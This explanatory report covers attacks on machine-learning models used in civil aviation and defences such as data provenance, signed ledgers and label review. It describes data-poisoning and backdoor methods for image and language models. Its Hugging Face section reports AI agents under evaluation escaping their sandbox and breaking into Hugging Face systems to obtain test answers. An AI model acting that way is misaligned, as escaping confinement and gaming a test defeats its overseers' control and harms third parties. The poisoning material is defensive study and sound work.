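# Protecting machine-learning models and their training environments in civil aviation against cyber threats

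## What machine learning do aircraft and ground systems use, and what has to be protected?

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. The result is a model, a function that turns an input into an output. For example, a model might turn a camera image into the position of a runway, or the tracks of two aircraft into a warning that they will pass too close. Companies that build avionics, the electronic systems of an aircraft, want models for jobs like these because the rules are hard to write by hand. Airlines and air traffic services want them for work on the ground. Before a model can be used on an aircraft, its makers must satisfy an aviation authority, usually the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

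Most of the aviation literature deals with models that fail by accident, but attackers can also make a model fail. They can tamper with the training examples, the computers that do the training, the parameters that training produces, or the scene in front of the camera. Each of these attacks targets a particular step in building or using a model.

### From data to a running model

To build a model that finds the runway in a picture, developers collect pictures taken on approaches to many airports, in different light and weather, and people label each one by marking the corners of the runway. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, describes the task mathematically. A function f gives the right answer for every input x. This function is hard to write down, but the labelled examples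 supply pairs (x, f(x) + δ), where δ is the small error from measuring and labelling. Training searches for a function f̂ that approximates f.

Developers split the examples into training, validation and test sets, as *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its outputs. A program runs a batch of pictures through the model, measures the error L between the outputs and the labels, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly to reduce it. The update is w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the size of the step. Every example therefore affects the weights, so anyone who controls some of the examples has some influence over the model. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training usually takes many.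 After each epoch, the developers run the model on the validation set to check whether it has memorised the training examples and does badly on others. They keep the test set until the end, then use it to estimate how well the model will perform on new pictures.

Developers of image models usually start with a model that someone else has trained on a large general collection of photographs. They commonly download this pretrained model and adjust its weights with their own data.

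Developers rarely put a trained model into service unchanged. Avionics computers have little spare memory and processing power, so developers prune the model (remove connections that contribute little) and quantise it (store each weight in fewer than the 32 bits normally used in training). They then freeze the result, called the inference model, load it onto the target hardware and test it again for speed, memory use and accuracy. Bello and colleagues point out that any change after the freeze reopens the entire qualification. EASA uses the term "AI/ML constituent" for the part of a system that contains one or more models and the software and hardware that run them.

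Training and inference take place on very different machines. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, describe the difference in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Training uses high-performance computers, with tools and programming languages that may be unsuitable for flight, while inference runs on small embedded processors. Both authorities are starting with models that stop learning before they enter service, so nobody can retrain one in flight by showing things to its camera. An attacker who wants to change what the model does has to tamper with it before it enters service or replace it.

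### Why checking the code is not enough

Engineers certify conventional aviation software by tracing each requirement to specific lines of code and each line back to a requirement, and by testing that the code does what the requirement says. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise, because untested code may do something that no requirement calls for.

Neither method works well on neural networks, the most common kind of model in these applications. A short program runs the network by repeatedly multiplying numbers by weights, adding them up and passing the result on. A model with a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker) can run on the same program as a model without one. The difference is in the weights, and engineers cannot identify requirements by reading them. Coverage also fails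 as a check because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage.

The remaining option is to test the model's behaviour on many inputs and generalise from those to the rest. This argument is statistical and holds for inputs that resemble those in the test set. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists the inputs that worry certifiers, including rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor data. An attacker's trigger also belongs on the list, and it is harder to test for because the attacker can choose one that no tester would think to try.

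EASA's approach makes this gap wider for security than for safety. The agency asks developers to identify the training environment, meaning the computers, software, accounts and data stores used to build the model, and to qualify it if they claim certification credit for it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers to rely on that environment as little as possible and to concentrate on the fixed inference model. This is reasonable protection against accidental errors, since a training fault that matters should show up in the finished model's performance, but it is weaker against a competent attacker, who will leave the measured performance unchanged.

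### Certification, and how an attack differs from an error

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a design meets the safety rules. The process begins with a safety assessment, in which engineers list the ways a system could fail, rate the effect of each failure on a scale from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", and set its maximum allowed probability per flight hour. The worst effect also determines the design assurance level (DAL), which states how rigorously the developer must build and check the software or hardware. The levels are A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) and E (no safety effect).

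The level depends on the use and hardly at all on the technology. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) assessed a small neural network that recognises which lamp is connected to an aircraft computer. If the network fails to recognise a lamp in the cabin lighting, there is no safety effect, because the emergency lights still work. The same failure in the emergency lighting is hazardous. Mistaking another device for a lamp could start a fire, which is catastrophic. They therefore assigned level D to the cabin lighting and level A to the emergency lighting.

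EASA does not currently accept models at level A or B, and the standard that industry committees are drafting for Europe and the United States covers only C and D. Being a small part of a larger system does not qualify a model for a less demanding level. Air traffic systems on the ground use a separate scale, the software assurance level, which works on the same principle.

These calculations cover only accidents. Luettig and colleagues remark that the process "assumes human-designed systems with good intentions", and somebody's decision to attack has no meaningful probability per flight hour. When a labeller accidentally marks a runway corner a few pixels off, the direction and the picture are random, so with enough pictures the errors largely cancel, and engineers can measure the remaining error on the test set. An attacker chooses which pictures to mislabel and in which direction, so the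 errors need not cancel. Random hardware faults strike one aircraft at a time, at a rate that engineers can estimate, whereas a tampered model is in every aircraft that received the same update. A second copy carried for redundancy will make the same mistake at the same moment.

Aviation rules therefore cover deliberate interference separately, as "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", with its own risk assessment and a security assurance level alongside the DAL. The effects of concern are still the same: a misled pilot or two aircraft too close together.

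### What is in service, approved or on trial

Bello and colleagues described aviation AI in 2024 as concentrated on cabin and other non-critical tasks. Schwinn, of the US avionics maker Avidyne, told Aerospace Testing International that neural networks had already analysed engine data, though never in a real-time, critical application. Luettig and colleagues were therefore too sweeping, if taken literally, when they wrote in 2024 that commercial aircraft had no AI components, "even in entertainment or ground systems". The American pilots' association AOPA made a narrower claim in late 2025, reporting that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation.

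The nearest candidate is visual traffic detection, in which a neural network detects other aircraft in camera images. Daedalean has developed two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes (with Avidyne) and Ailumina Vista for helicopters, both at DAL C. PilotEye can detect a small Cessna at two miles and a 9 kg drone at a few hundred yards. By June 2025 the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits, and AIN (2025) reported that certification was expected at the end of that year. The head of EASA's AI programme, Guillaume Soudain, spoke of early 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026), a September 2026 survey of products for private flying, still featured PilotEye prominently, but public reports leave it unclear whether either authority has issued the certificate. Avidyne eventually wants to couple the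 detector to an autopilot, which would change the security problem considerably because the autopilot could act on a false warning without a pilot first looking out of the window to check.

In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected a different product to come first, a system that warns the crew when the aircraft is likely to run off the end of the runway. The same article shows a Daedalean landing-guidance display being tested on a tablet in a small jet's cockpit. Camera-based landing aids have otherwise served mainly as worked examples for regulators.

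The most advanced documented case in the United States is deliberately modest. Collins Aerospace replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a compact neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function is rated DAL D. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance in an issue paper, a document that settles novel certification questions for one project. The agreement does not establish that airlines are flying with the function. This negotiated process is an exception to the statement in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) that no certification process for AI-based systems exists, although there is no general process.

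Machine learning for collision avoidance is at an earlier stage. ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It looks up this advice in precalculated tables that are too large to store comfortably on certified avionics. A neural network can imitate the tables in much less memory, though with some errors. Researchers have proposed adding a "Safety Net", a hybrid arrangement that saves memory while ensuring that the advice stays correct. Werner and colleagues used a research system of this kind as their test case. The Merlin Pilot is more ambitious. It flew a Cessna Caravan labelled "experimental" with a reporter on board and answered radio calls from a mock controller, according to CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes*.

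Airlines use models every day on the ground. *How AI is already changing commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes models that use sensor records to predict which parts will need repair, find damage in photographs of aircraft, and analyze routes, fuel and weather for flight planning. People make the final decisions, but a wrong prediction about a part can still affect the aircraft if a mechanic relies on it and leaves the part in place.

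The use of machine learning in air traffic control is less clear. Waller's list of use cases in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes conflict detection, traffic flow management and cameras that watch runways for debris and wildlife. The worked examples in EASA's concept paper include predicting climb and descent rates and spacing arrivals on final approach. A tool's inclusion on a regulator's list doesn't show that any control centre uses it. Siff reports that the FAA plans to use AI in air traffic control by 2028. The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told CNN that controllers would keep control of the airspace. The evidence for machine learning in surveillance, which means tracking where aircraft are, comes mostly from research. "Security and surveillance" made up 23% of the applications in the 70 articles that Luettig and colleagues reviewed, but they describe that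 group largely in terms of detecting cyberattacks.

EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and, as of September 2026, had yet to respond to public comments on them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

### Two examples and their assets

Two fictional systems will make the attacks and protections concrete. Neither represents a product in service.

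The landing aid follows the outline of a Daedalean design that AIN (2024) described. A neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera on a small aircraft to find the runway the pilot has selected. A display shows where the runway is and how far the aircraft is from the approach path, both sideways and vertically. The system also outputs an uncertainty estimate and a flag that shows when the pilot should disregard the system. It works by day in good visibility and cannot steer the aircraft. Suppose that it is rated DAL C, contractors labelled the runway corners by hand, the developer started from a public pretrained image model, and mechanics load updates in the hangar from a maintenance laptop.

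The conflict tool runs in an air traffic control centre. It uses radar tracks, position reports broadcast by aircraft, flight plans and wind forecasts to predict where each flight will be over the next twenty minutes, and highlights pairs predicted to pass too close to each other. The controller decides what to do. The tool's training labels come from recordings of where flights actually went. This avoids the cost of labelling by hand, but anyone who falsifies the recordings also falsifies the labels. Suppose that the supplier bought a pretrained trajectory model from another company, adapted it, and sends new versions over a network link. Suppose also that an older, conventionally programmed alarm still warns of conflicts a minute or two away.

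An asset is anything whose loss would help an attacker or harm the system. For each asset, security engineers ask what would happen if an outsider read it (loss of secrecy), if someone altered it (loss of integrity), and if it were missing when needed (loss of availability).

| Asset | Secrecy lost | Integrity lost | Availability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data: approach pictures; recorded tracks and flight plans | No immediate danger. An outsider learns which airports, light or traffic patterns the data barely cover, and so where the model is probably weak. | Training builds in a false rule. The runway appears to one side at some airports, or the tool overlooks one kind of crossing traffic. | The developer cannot retrain the model or investigate a fault properly. |
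| Labels: runway corners; later positions of flights | Adds little to the loss of the raw data. | Genuine pictures teach wrong corners. Real conflicts pass as safe. | Correction of a faulty model waits for new labels. |
| Training code | Helps an outsider build a close copy of either model. | The code can change data or weights during a run and leave the stored data clean. | Nobody can reproduce the model for an investigator. |
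| Borrowed pretrained model | The image model is public already. Knowing which one the developer chose helps an attacker to prepare. | Hidden behaviour can carry over into the landing aid or the conflict tool. | The developer cannot rebuild from the same starting point. |
| Weights held by the developer | An attacker can search in private for pictures or tracks that give wrong outputs. | Every inference model made from them inherits the change. | A repair may mean training again from the start. |
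| Inference model in the aircraft or control centre | As for the weights, but with the exact version in service. | The display misplaces the runway. The tool misses conflicts or invents them. | The pilot flies the approach by eye. Controllers search for conflicts themselves and may have to accept fewer flights. |
| Input sensors: camera; radar, position reports and plan feeds | Little harm to safety. | An intact model gives a wrong output from a false scene or a false track. | The landing aid should raise its flag. Flights without tracks drop out of the predictions. |
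| Update channel: maintenance laptop; network link | An outsider copies the inference model on its way to the user. | One altered file reaches a whole fleet or several control centres. | A model with a known fault stays in service. |

In both examples, loss of secrecy makes a later attack easier but does not endanger anyone by itself. Loss of availability is mostly tolerable for the landing aid, because the pilot can see the runway. It is more serious for the conflict tool if the centre has come to handle more traffic than controllers could manage without it.

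Loss of integrity is the serious concern, and a small error can be worse than a large one. A pilot will ignore a display that puts the runway in an obviously wrong place, but if it shows the runway slightly short of its true position and the validity flag indicates no fault, the aircraft could descend below the proper path before the pilot notices. The conflict tool is most dangerous when it misses a conflict, because controllers have no prompt to check a pair of flights it has not highlighted. False conflicts do harm more slowly, as controllers who see enough of them stop paying attention to the real ones.

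## How can an attacker corrupt a model while it is being trained?

An attacker can poison a model by altering its training data, or a component used in training, to change what the model learns. In the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), engineers from GE Aerospace, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman identified two sources of tampering risk during development, the data set and the environment in which developers build the model. They judged that aviation guidance at the time gave no protection against poisoning.

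### The attacker's problem in mathematical form

Suppose the developer holds a set D of honest examples and the attacker can slip in a set P of at most k others. Training returns the weights with the smallest total error over both sets:

ŵ(P) = argmin_w Σ L(f̂(x; w), y), summed over all (x, y) in D ∪ P

The attacker also has a list T of inputs x, each with the wrong output t that the model should give for it. The attacker's problem is to choose P so as to

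minimise Σ L(f̂(x; ŵ(P)), t), summed over all (x, t) in T,
subject to |P| ≤ k and A(ŵ(P)) ≥ a*

Here A is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and a* is the lowest accuracy the developer will accept. The limit k is small because each altered example increases the chance of discovery. An attacker who changes existing examples instead of adding new ones faces the same problem, except that the originals of those examples are removed from D.

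Optimising P is difficult because the attacker has to train a model to test each candidate, and that training is itself an optimisation. Nobody can do this for every possible P. In the experiments below, the researchers instead write examples of the behaviour they want and rely on training to make the model copy it.

### Altered data and labels

An attacker who wants to change stored pictures or tracks needs write access to the developer's data store, or a job with a company that collects the data. Changing labels can require less access. An attacker could change the labels on the landing aid's pictures with one contractor's labelling account, without altering the pictures themselves.

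A rough calculation shows how much a few altered labels can change a model's output. Suppose the landing aid's developer has 100,000 pictures, 200 of which show the runway at one small airport, and a contractor shifts the labelled runway corners by ten pixels in 40 of those 200. If training minimises squared error and the model cannot distinguish the altered pictures from the other 160, its best output is the average label, y + pΔ, where y is the correct label, p the altered share and Δ the shift. The predicted runway position moves by 0.2 × 10 = 2 pixels, although the contractor has altered only 0.04% of the labels. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the model uses the same weights for all the airports and correctly labelled pictures of other runways reduce the shift. Minimising absolute error instead would make the best output the median label, which hardly moves when one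 fifth of the labels are altered.

The test set may not reveal the shift if the same contractor labelled the test pictures in the same way, because the model's wrong answers would then match the wrong labels.

An attacker can poison training data taken from the public internet without any access to the developer's systems. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) introduced two such attacks and examined their feasibility on ten popular datasets. The first targets large image collections, many of which, for reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, exist only as lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the pictures. Someone who gains control of an address can serve a different picture from the one the curators saw. The second attack, frontrunning, targets datasets built from periodic snapshots of websites that anyone can edit. An attacker who can predict the time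 of a snapshot makes a malicious edit just before it, and the edit stays in the dataset even if a moderator removes it from the site minutes later. The researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

An avionics developer would rarely train directly on such collections, since it can commission its own flights and pictures. They matter because other people build general-purpose pretrained models from this kind of material.

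### Backdoors and the accuracy test

The shifted labels in the example cause an error on every approach to one airport, so a single test flight there might expose them. A backdoor is more selective because T in the formula contains only inputs with the attacker's trigger.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the attack its standard form. An attacker who could redesign the model might add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the output. But the user usually specifies the design, so the attacker has to produce the same behaviour through the weights alone. Gu and colleagues tested whether training on poisoned examples could produce such weights.

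The researchers began with a small network that reads handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner that is always dark in the original pictures. The researchers copied randomly chosen training pictures, added the trigger, changed the labels and retrained the network. They tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean pictures rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell slightly, and the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of the pictures with the trigger. In a variant that changed every digit to the next one up, the attack still worked when poisoned pictures made up 10% of the training set. The researchers also found filters in the network that had learned to respond specifically to the trigger.

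A second experiment was closer to how a camera on a vehicle would be used. Gu and colleagues trained a detector on 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs so that it would classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if the stop sign carried a sticker about the size of a Post-it note.

| Model | Average accuracy without sticker | Accuracy on speed-limit signs without sticker | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
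|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The researchers then stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but it showed that a trigger digitally added to images could also work as a physical object.

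An ordinary accuracy test misses a backdoor for a simple reason. If a share q of the test inputs contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is

A_test = (1 − q) × A_clean + q × A_trigger

and q is normally zero. Even a trigger that occurs by chance in one approach picture in a million has only about a 1% chance of appearing anywhere in a test set of 10,000. If it did appear, the developer would see one more error among many. Cruder poisoning is easier to catch. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a shared training system in which poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. They point out that a validation set would have revealed it.

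The traffic-sign attack may be easier to detect than the averages suggest. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by between 3.6 and 12 percentage points, which a developer who tested each class separately might well notice. However, the developer would need an unpoisoned model for comparison, and without one may attribute the low accuracy to difficult images.

A backdoor in the landing aid would shift the estimated position of the runway by a chosen amount, rather than swap one label for another. The trigger would have to be visible from the air at different distances, angles and light levels, which is harder to achieve than brightening a pixel in an image. The system's uncertainty estimate might not expose the attack, because such estimates tend to rise when an image is unlike the training data, and the attacker has added images with the trigger to that data, labelled as if they were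 routine.

### How many poisoned examples suffice?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger training set dilutes the effect of poisoned samples on language models. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model received text in proportion to its size, so the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

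The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began like an ordinary document, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random fragments of words. A model with the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

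The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch from English to German after the trigger. In the other, the researchers poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples were mixed in.

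The averaging formula from the runway example suggests why diluting the poisoned data fails. In that example, p was the altered share of the pictures that the model could not tell apart, and unaltered pictures of the same runway counteracted the altered ones. A well-chosen trigger appears only in poisoned examples, so p is 100% among inputs with the trigger, however much other data the developer adds. The trigger must still appear often enough during training for the model to learn it, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this depends on the number of successive weight updates that include poisoned data.

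This reasoning should also hold for a small avionics model, so a developer should not count on a large data set to protect against a backdoor. The figure of 250 does not apply to such a model, because it is for documents of about 1,700 word fragments each, models far larger than would fit on avionics hardware, and a crude effect, gibberish, that is easier to teach than a precise displacement of a runway. The 10% in the digit experiment is no guide either, because it is a share at which the attack worked, not the smallest share that would work.

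An attacker might need fewer poisoned examples to corrupt an image model than a language model. An image model is usually trained for many epochs, so each poisoned picture contributes to many updates, whereas a language model is typically trained on most of its text only once. But 250 poisoned pictures may be easier to notice, because they are a larger share of an aviation data set than 250 web pages are of the internet, and a person may look at them. Neither *BadNets* nor the language-model study tested whether a backdoor survives pruning and quantising.

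The two cases differ most in the access an attacker needs. Anyone can publish a web page that a language model's developer may collect. An attacker who wants to add pictures to the landing aid's own training set needs an insider or a stolen account at the developer or one of its contractors. Souly and colleagues suggest that attackers might also use infiltrated contractors against language models, but note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning web data.

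### Pretrained models and software libraries

An attacker can avoid that obstacle by going through the supply chain, which requires no access to the avionics company. The attacker can publish a poisoned pretrained model, take over the account of someone who has published a good one, or replace the file on its way to the developer.

A backdoor in a pretrained model can survive retraining on clean data. Gu and colleagues adapted their poisoned US sign detector to Swedish signs. They kept the layers that extract shapes from the picture and retrained the layers that turn those shapes into an answer, which is a common way to reuse an image model. The adapted model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model adapted from an original without the backdoor. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other model. The layers they kept still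 contained the neurons that responded to the trigger.

The effect was modest, so the researchers strengthened it by multiplying the weights leading into those neurons. A factor of 20 cut accuracy to 45.1% on signs with the trigger, but also to 68.3% on clean signs. A developer choosing between several pretrained models might reject this one for performing worse. The effect that survived was also only a general loss of accuracy when the trigger was present. The experiment does not show that a backdoor producing a specific false runway position could survive such an adaptation.

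The conflict tool is more exposed in this respect because its pretrained model was already built for the same task, predicting flight paths. A dishonest seller, or someone who broke into an honest seller's systems, could build in a particular wrong prediction that might survive further training.

A software library runs as a program inside the training environment, with the training job's permissions, whereas a pretrained model can usually do harm only through its outputs. A compromised library can read or change the data, or copy the weights. To compromise a library, an attacker needs control of its publishing account, its source code or the server from which developers download it. Some datasets and model files can also cause code to run when a program opens them, so they can pose the same risk.

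### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, suffered an intrusion in July 2026 that tested parts of this supply chain. The intruders were AI models that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skill. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were supposed to have no internet access. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a server product that stores copies of software packages for developers, and attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July to find the answers to their test. OpenAI described their actions as unintended.

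Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset exploited flaws in the software that processes uploads and ran code on one of the company's machines. From there the intruder collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of linked computers). On 27 July, Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which the IT firm noze summarised in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. One of the flaws let a dataset's configuration point to files on the company's machine, which exposed passwords and program code without any code being run. Later the intruder obtained a credential that, because of a configuration mistake, gave administrator rights over several clusters. The intruder also gained permission to write to Hugging Face's source code, and proposed a change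 to see how the automated build system would respond.

Hugging Face's first disclosure reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or the applications that users host on the site. According to noze, the later report confirmed that the intruder had read five datasets containing solutions to hacking tests, as well as an internal database, but had not written to the database. Reviewers found no unauthorised changes to the source code. The published software packages also matched their expected digests, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if the file does.

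Hugging Face verified that its own software packages were clean, but for hosted models it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions that the company was "able to recover", according to its report as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). A commentary, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that the absence of an unauthorised package does not mean the intruder lacked the access to make one. When noze wrote its summary, no independent forensic team had confirmed the company's account.

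The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI's agents took over two user accounts and sent unusual files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers found no evidence that this led to a breach. But an attacker who wants to poison a model may need only a user account, because its owner can normally upload a new version of a model without access to the site's internal systems.

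The breach is therefore evidence that an intruder can gain access, but not that any model was poisoned. This intruder wanted test answers and came within reach of the code behind a major source of pretrained models. One who wanted to alter a model would have looked for different files. Comparing digests would reveal a change made to a file after its publication, but not a backdoor already present when the publisher first uploaded the model.

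### Training code and settings

An attacker inside the developer's environment can poison the training data without changing the stored copy. A few lines in the training program can add a trigger to some of the pictures after they are loaded and change their labels in memory. The poisoned examples disappear when the run ends, so anyone who later inspects the data store finds only unaltered pictures. This attack requires write access to the training code or control of the account that runs the job, so the likely attackers are an employee, an intruder with stolen credentials, or a contractor that trains the model for the developer.

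*BadNets* mainly considers outsourced training. Gu and colleagues assume that the trainer can change anything, including the data, the step size, the number of examples per update and the finished weights, as long as the model has the design and accuracy the customer ordered. In some of the digit experiments, they had to adjust the training settings before the network learned the backdoor properly.

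An attacker who can change only the training settings can do less. Ending training early, or giving less weight to pictures taken in haze, would make the landing aid worse in certain conditions, but changing settings alone gives the model no examples of a trigger. A developer could also mistake such a change for poor engineering, though tests of the finished model in haze should still expose the weakness.

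### Operational data in retraining

Developers may update a model with data recorded in service, some of which comes from sources that outsiders can influence. The conflict tool is the clearer example because it relies partly on aircraft position broadcasts, known as ADS-B. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) describes how attackers can alter or invent ADS-B messages because the system lacks security controls, using affordable software-defined radios that can transmit over long distances. The study is about detecting false messages, but the same messages could end up in a training set.

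The attacker would need a transmitter within range of a receiver and some knowledge of how the supplier selects recordings, but no access to the supplier's computers. If the falsified track were consistent, the label derived from it would also be false. Radar makes this harder, because an invented aircraft produces no echo and a displaced one produces an echo that doesn't match its broadcast position. A supplier that retrains on position broadcasts alone, perhaps for areas without radar coverage, can't make that comparison.

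The volume of genuine traffic helps against some of these attacks. An attacker who wants the tool to misjudge ordinary descents has to outweigh thousands of genuine tracks, and by the averaging formula, a small share of false tracks produces only a small error. There are almost no genuine tracks to outweigh if the attacker ties the false behaviour to a rare combination of route and speed. Either attack is slow, because the tool does not change until the supplier releases a retrained version.

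These attacks are largely untested in practice. Published poisoning experiments on runway images, aircraft position broadcasts, flight trajectories or engine data are hard to find, and the closest work concerns road vehicles. Even for road vehicles, the 2024 review *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* found few poisoning studies and no known incidents. One attack it lists is a camera backdoor that makes a system detect lanes wrongly, and detecting lanes resembles finding the edges of a runway.

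*Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) is the nearest match for the conflict tool. It describes itself as the first backdoor attack on models that predict the paths of road vehicles; earlier attacks on such models altered only the inputs of a finished model. The researchers had to adapt the usual measures of success, because a predicted path is not simply right or wrong as a traffic-sign label is. The conflict tool would need similar but stricter measures, since an error of a few hundred metres may be harmless for one pair of aircraft and hide a conflict for another. Road traffic is also an imperfect guide because the conflict tool predicts twenty minutes ahead, rather than a few seconds, and uses flight plans and wind forecasts. These additional inputs may limit how far a false track can shift its prediction.

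## How can training data and the training environment be protected?

Developers can protect a model at every step from collecting data to releasing the finished weights. Most published guidance on this comes from outside aviation. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint advice from the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard, EN 304 223, for all types of AI system. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), has published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that also reviews defences and their weaknesses.

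### Recording where the data came from

Provenance is the record of where each item of data came from and what happened to it afterwards. For one of the landing aid's pictures, it might include the flight, camera, airport and time, the contractor who marked the runway corners, and every later change. ETSI requires developers who use public data to document how they obtained it, because if anyone discovers poisoning, it will probably be after training. It recommends recording at least the source, date and time.

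These records are most useful for cleaning up the training data after a breach. If the developer learns that someone stole a contractor's account, it can remove every picture added or changed through that account and retrain the model. Without the records, it would have to discard far more data or keep some that it cannot trust. NIST also describes "poison forensics", which traces an attack noticed in service back to the training examples responsible.

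Provenance does not help when a genuine source supplies false data. The conflict tool's records could correctly show which receiver picked up a false position broadcast, and when. The NSA suggests requiring data suppliers to certify that their data contain nothing known to be compromised, but an honest supplier could sign such a certificate without knowing that the data were poisoned.

### Hashing and signing the data

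An attacker with access to the data store could change a picture after the developer has recorded its origin. A cryptographic hash makes such a change detectable, because it is a digest of the file designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same digest. An attacker who can replace a picture may also be able to replace the hash stored beside it, so the developer adds a digital signature, computed from the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can create a valid one.

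NSA recommends that developers sign the original data, that whoever makes a later revision signs it too, and that all changes go into an append-only ledger. A common way to build such a ledger is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

h_i = H(entry_i ‖ h_{i−1})

The symbol ‖ means the program joins the two pieces before hashing them. If someone alters entry 500, its hash and every later hash change. The developer can detect this by comparing the latest hash with a copy kept elsewhere. NSA also recommends checking the database's certificate at the start of every training run. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database.

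Hashes also protect public image collections against someone who buys expired web addresses and swaps the pictures. The NSA estimates that controlling enough addresses for this attack costs about $1,000 for many collections and as little as $60 for some. If the curators publish a hash for each picture, people who download the collection can discard any that do not match. Hashes do not protect against someone who edits a website just before a scheduled snapshot, because the curators would hash the malicious version. Curators can make that attack harder by taking snapshots in random order or delaying edits until someone has reviewed them.

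A signature can reveal only changes made to the data between signing and the signature check. It therefore does not reveal pictures that were already false when they arrived, or changes that the training program makes to them in memory after the check.

### Labels and their approval

A contractor can deliberately misplace the runway corners and still put a valid signature on the labels. The developer can guard against this by having one person draw the corners and another approve them, using separate accounts that each allow only one of these tasks. It is better still to have two people label the same picture independently. A deliberate shift of ten pixels would then appear as a disagreement larger than normal labelling error.

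Separating the jobs stops one dishonest labeller or one stolen account, but not two people working together. It also does not prevent what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls the pictures but not the labels. Both people approve the labels because they are correct. Such attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that also change the labels.

Labelling everything twice is expensive, and a developer might prefer to check a random sample. Suppose an attacker has poisoned k = 100 of the landing aid's N = 100,000 pictures, and a reviewer looks at n of them. Each poisoned picture has a chance n/N of appearing in the sample, so the chance that none does is approximately

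P(miss) ≈ (1 − n/N)^k

For n = 1,000 this is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For n = 3,000 it falls to about 5%, so the reviewer has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises every poisoned picture they check. A reviewer who recognises only half of the poisoned pictures would need to check about 6,000 pictures for the same 95% chance, and one who recognises none would gain nothing from a larger sample. NSA acknowledges that subtle edits can look valid to human reviewers and still affect a model.

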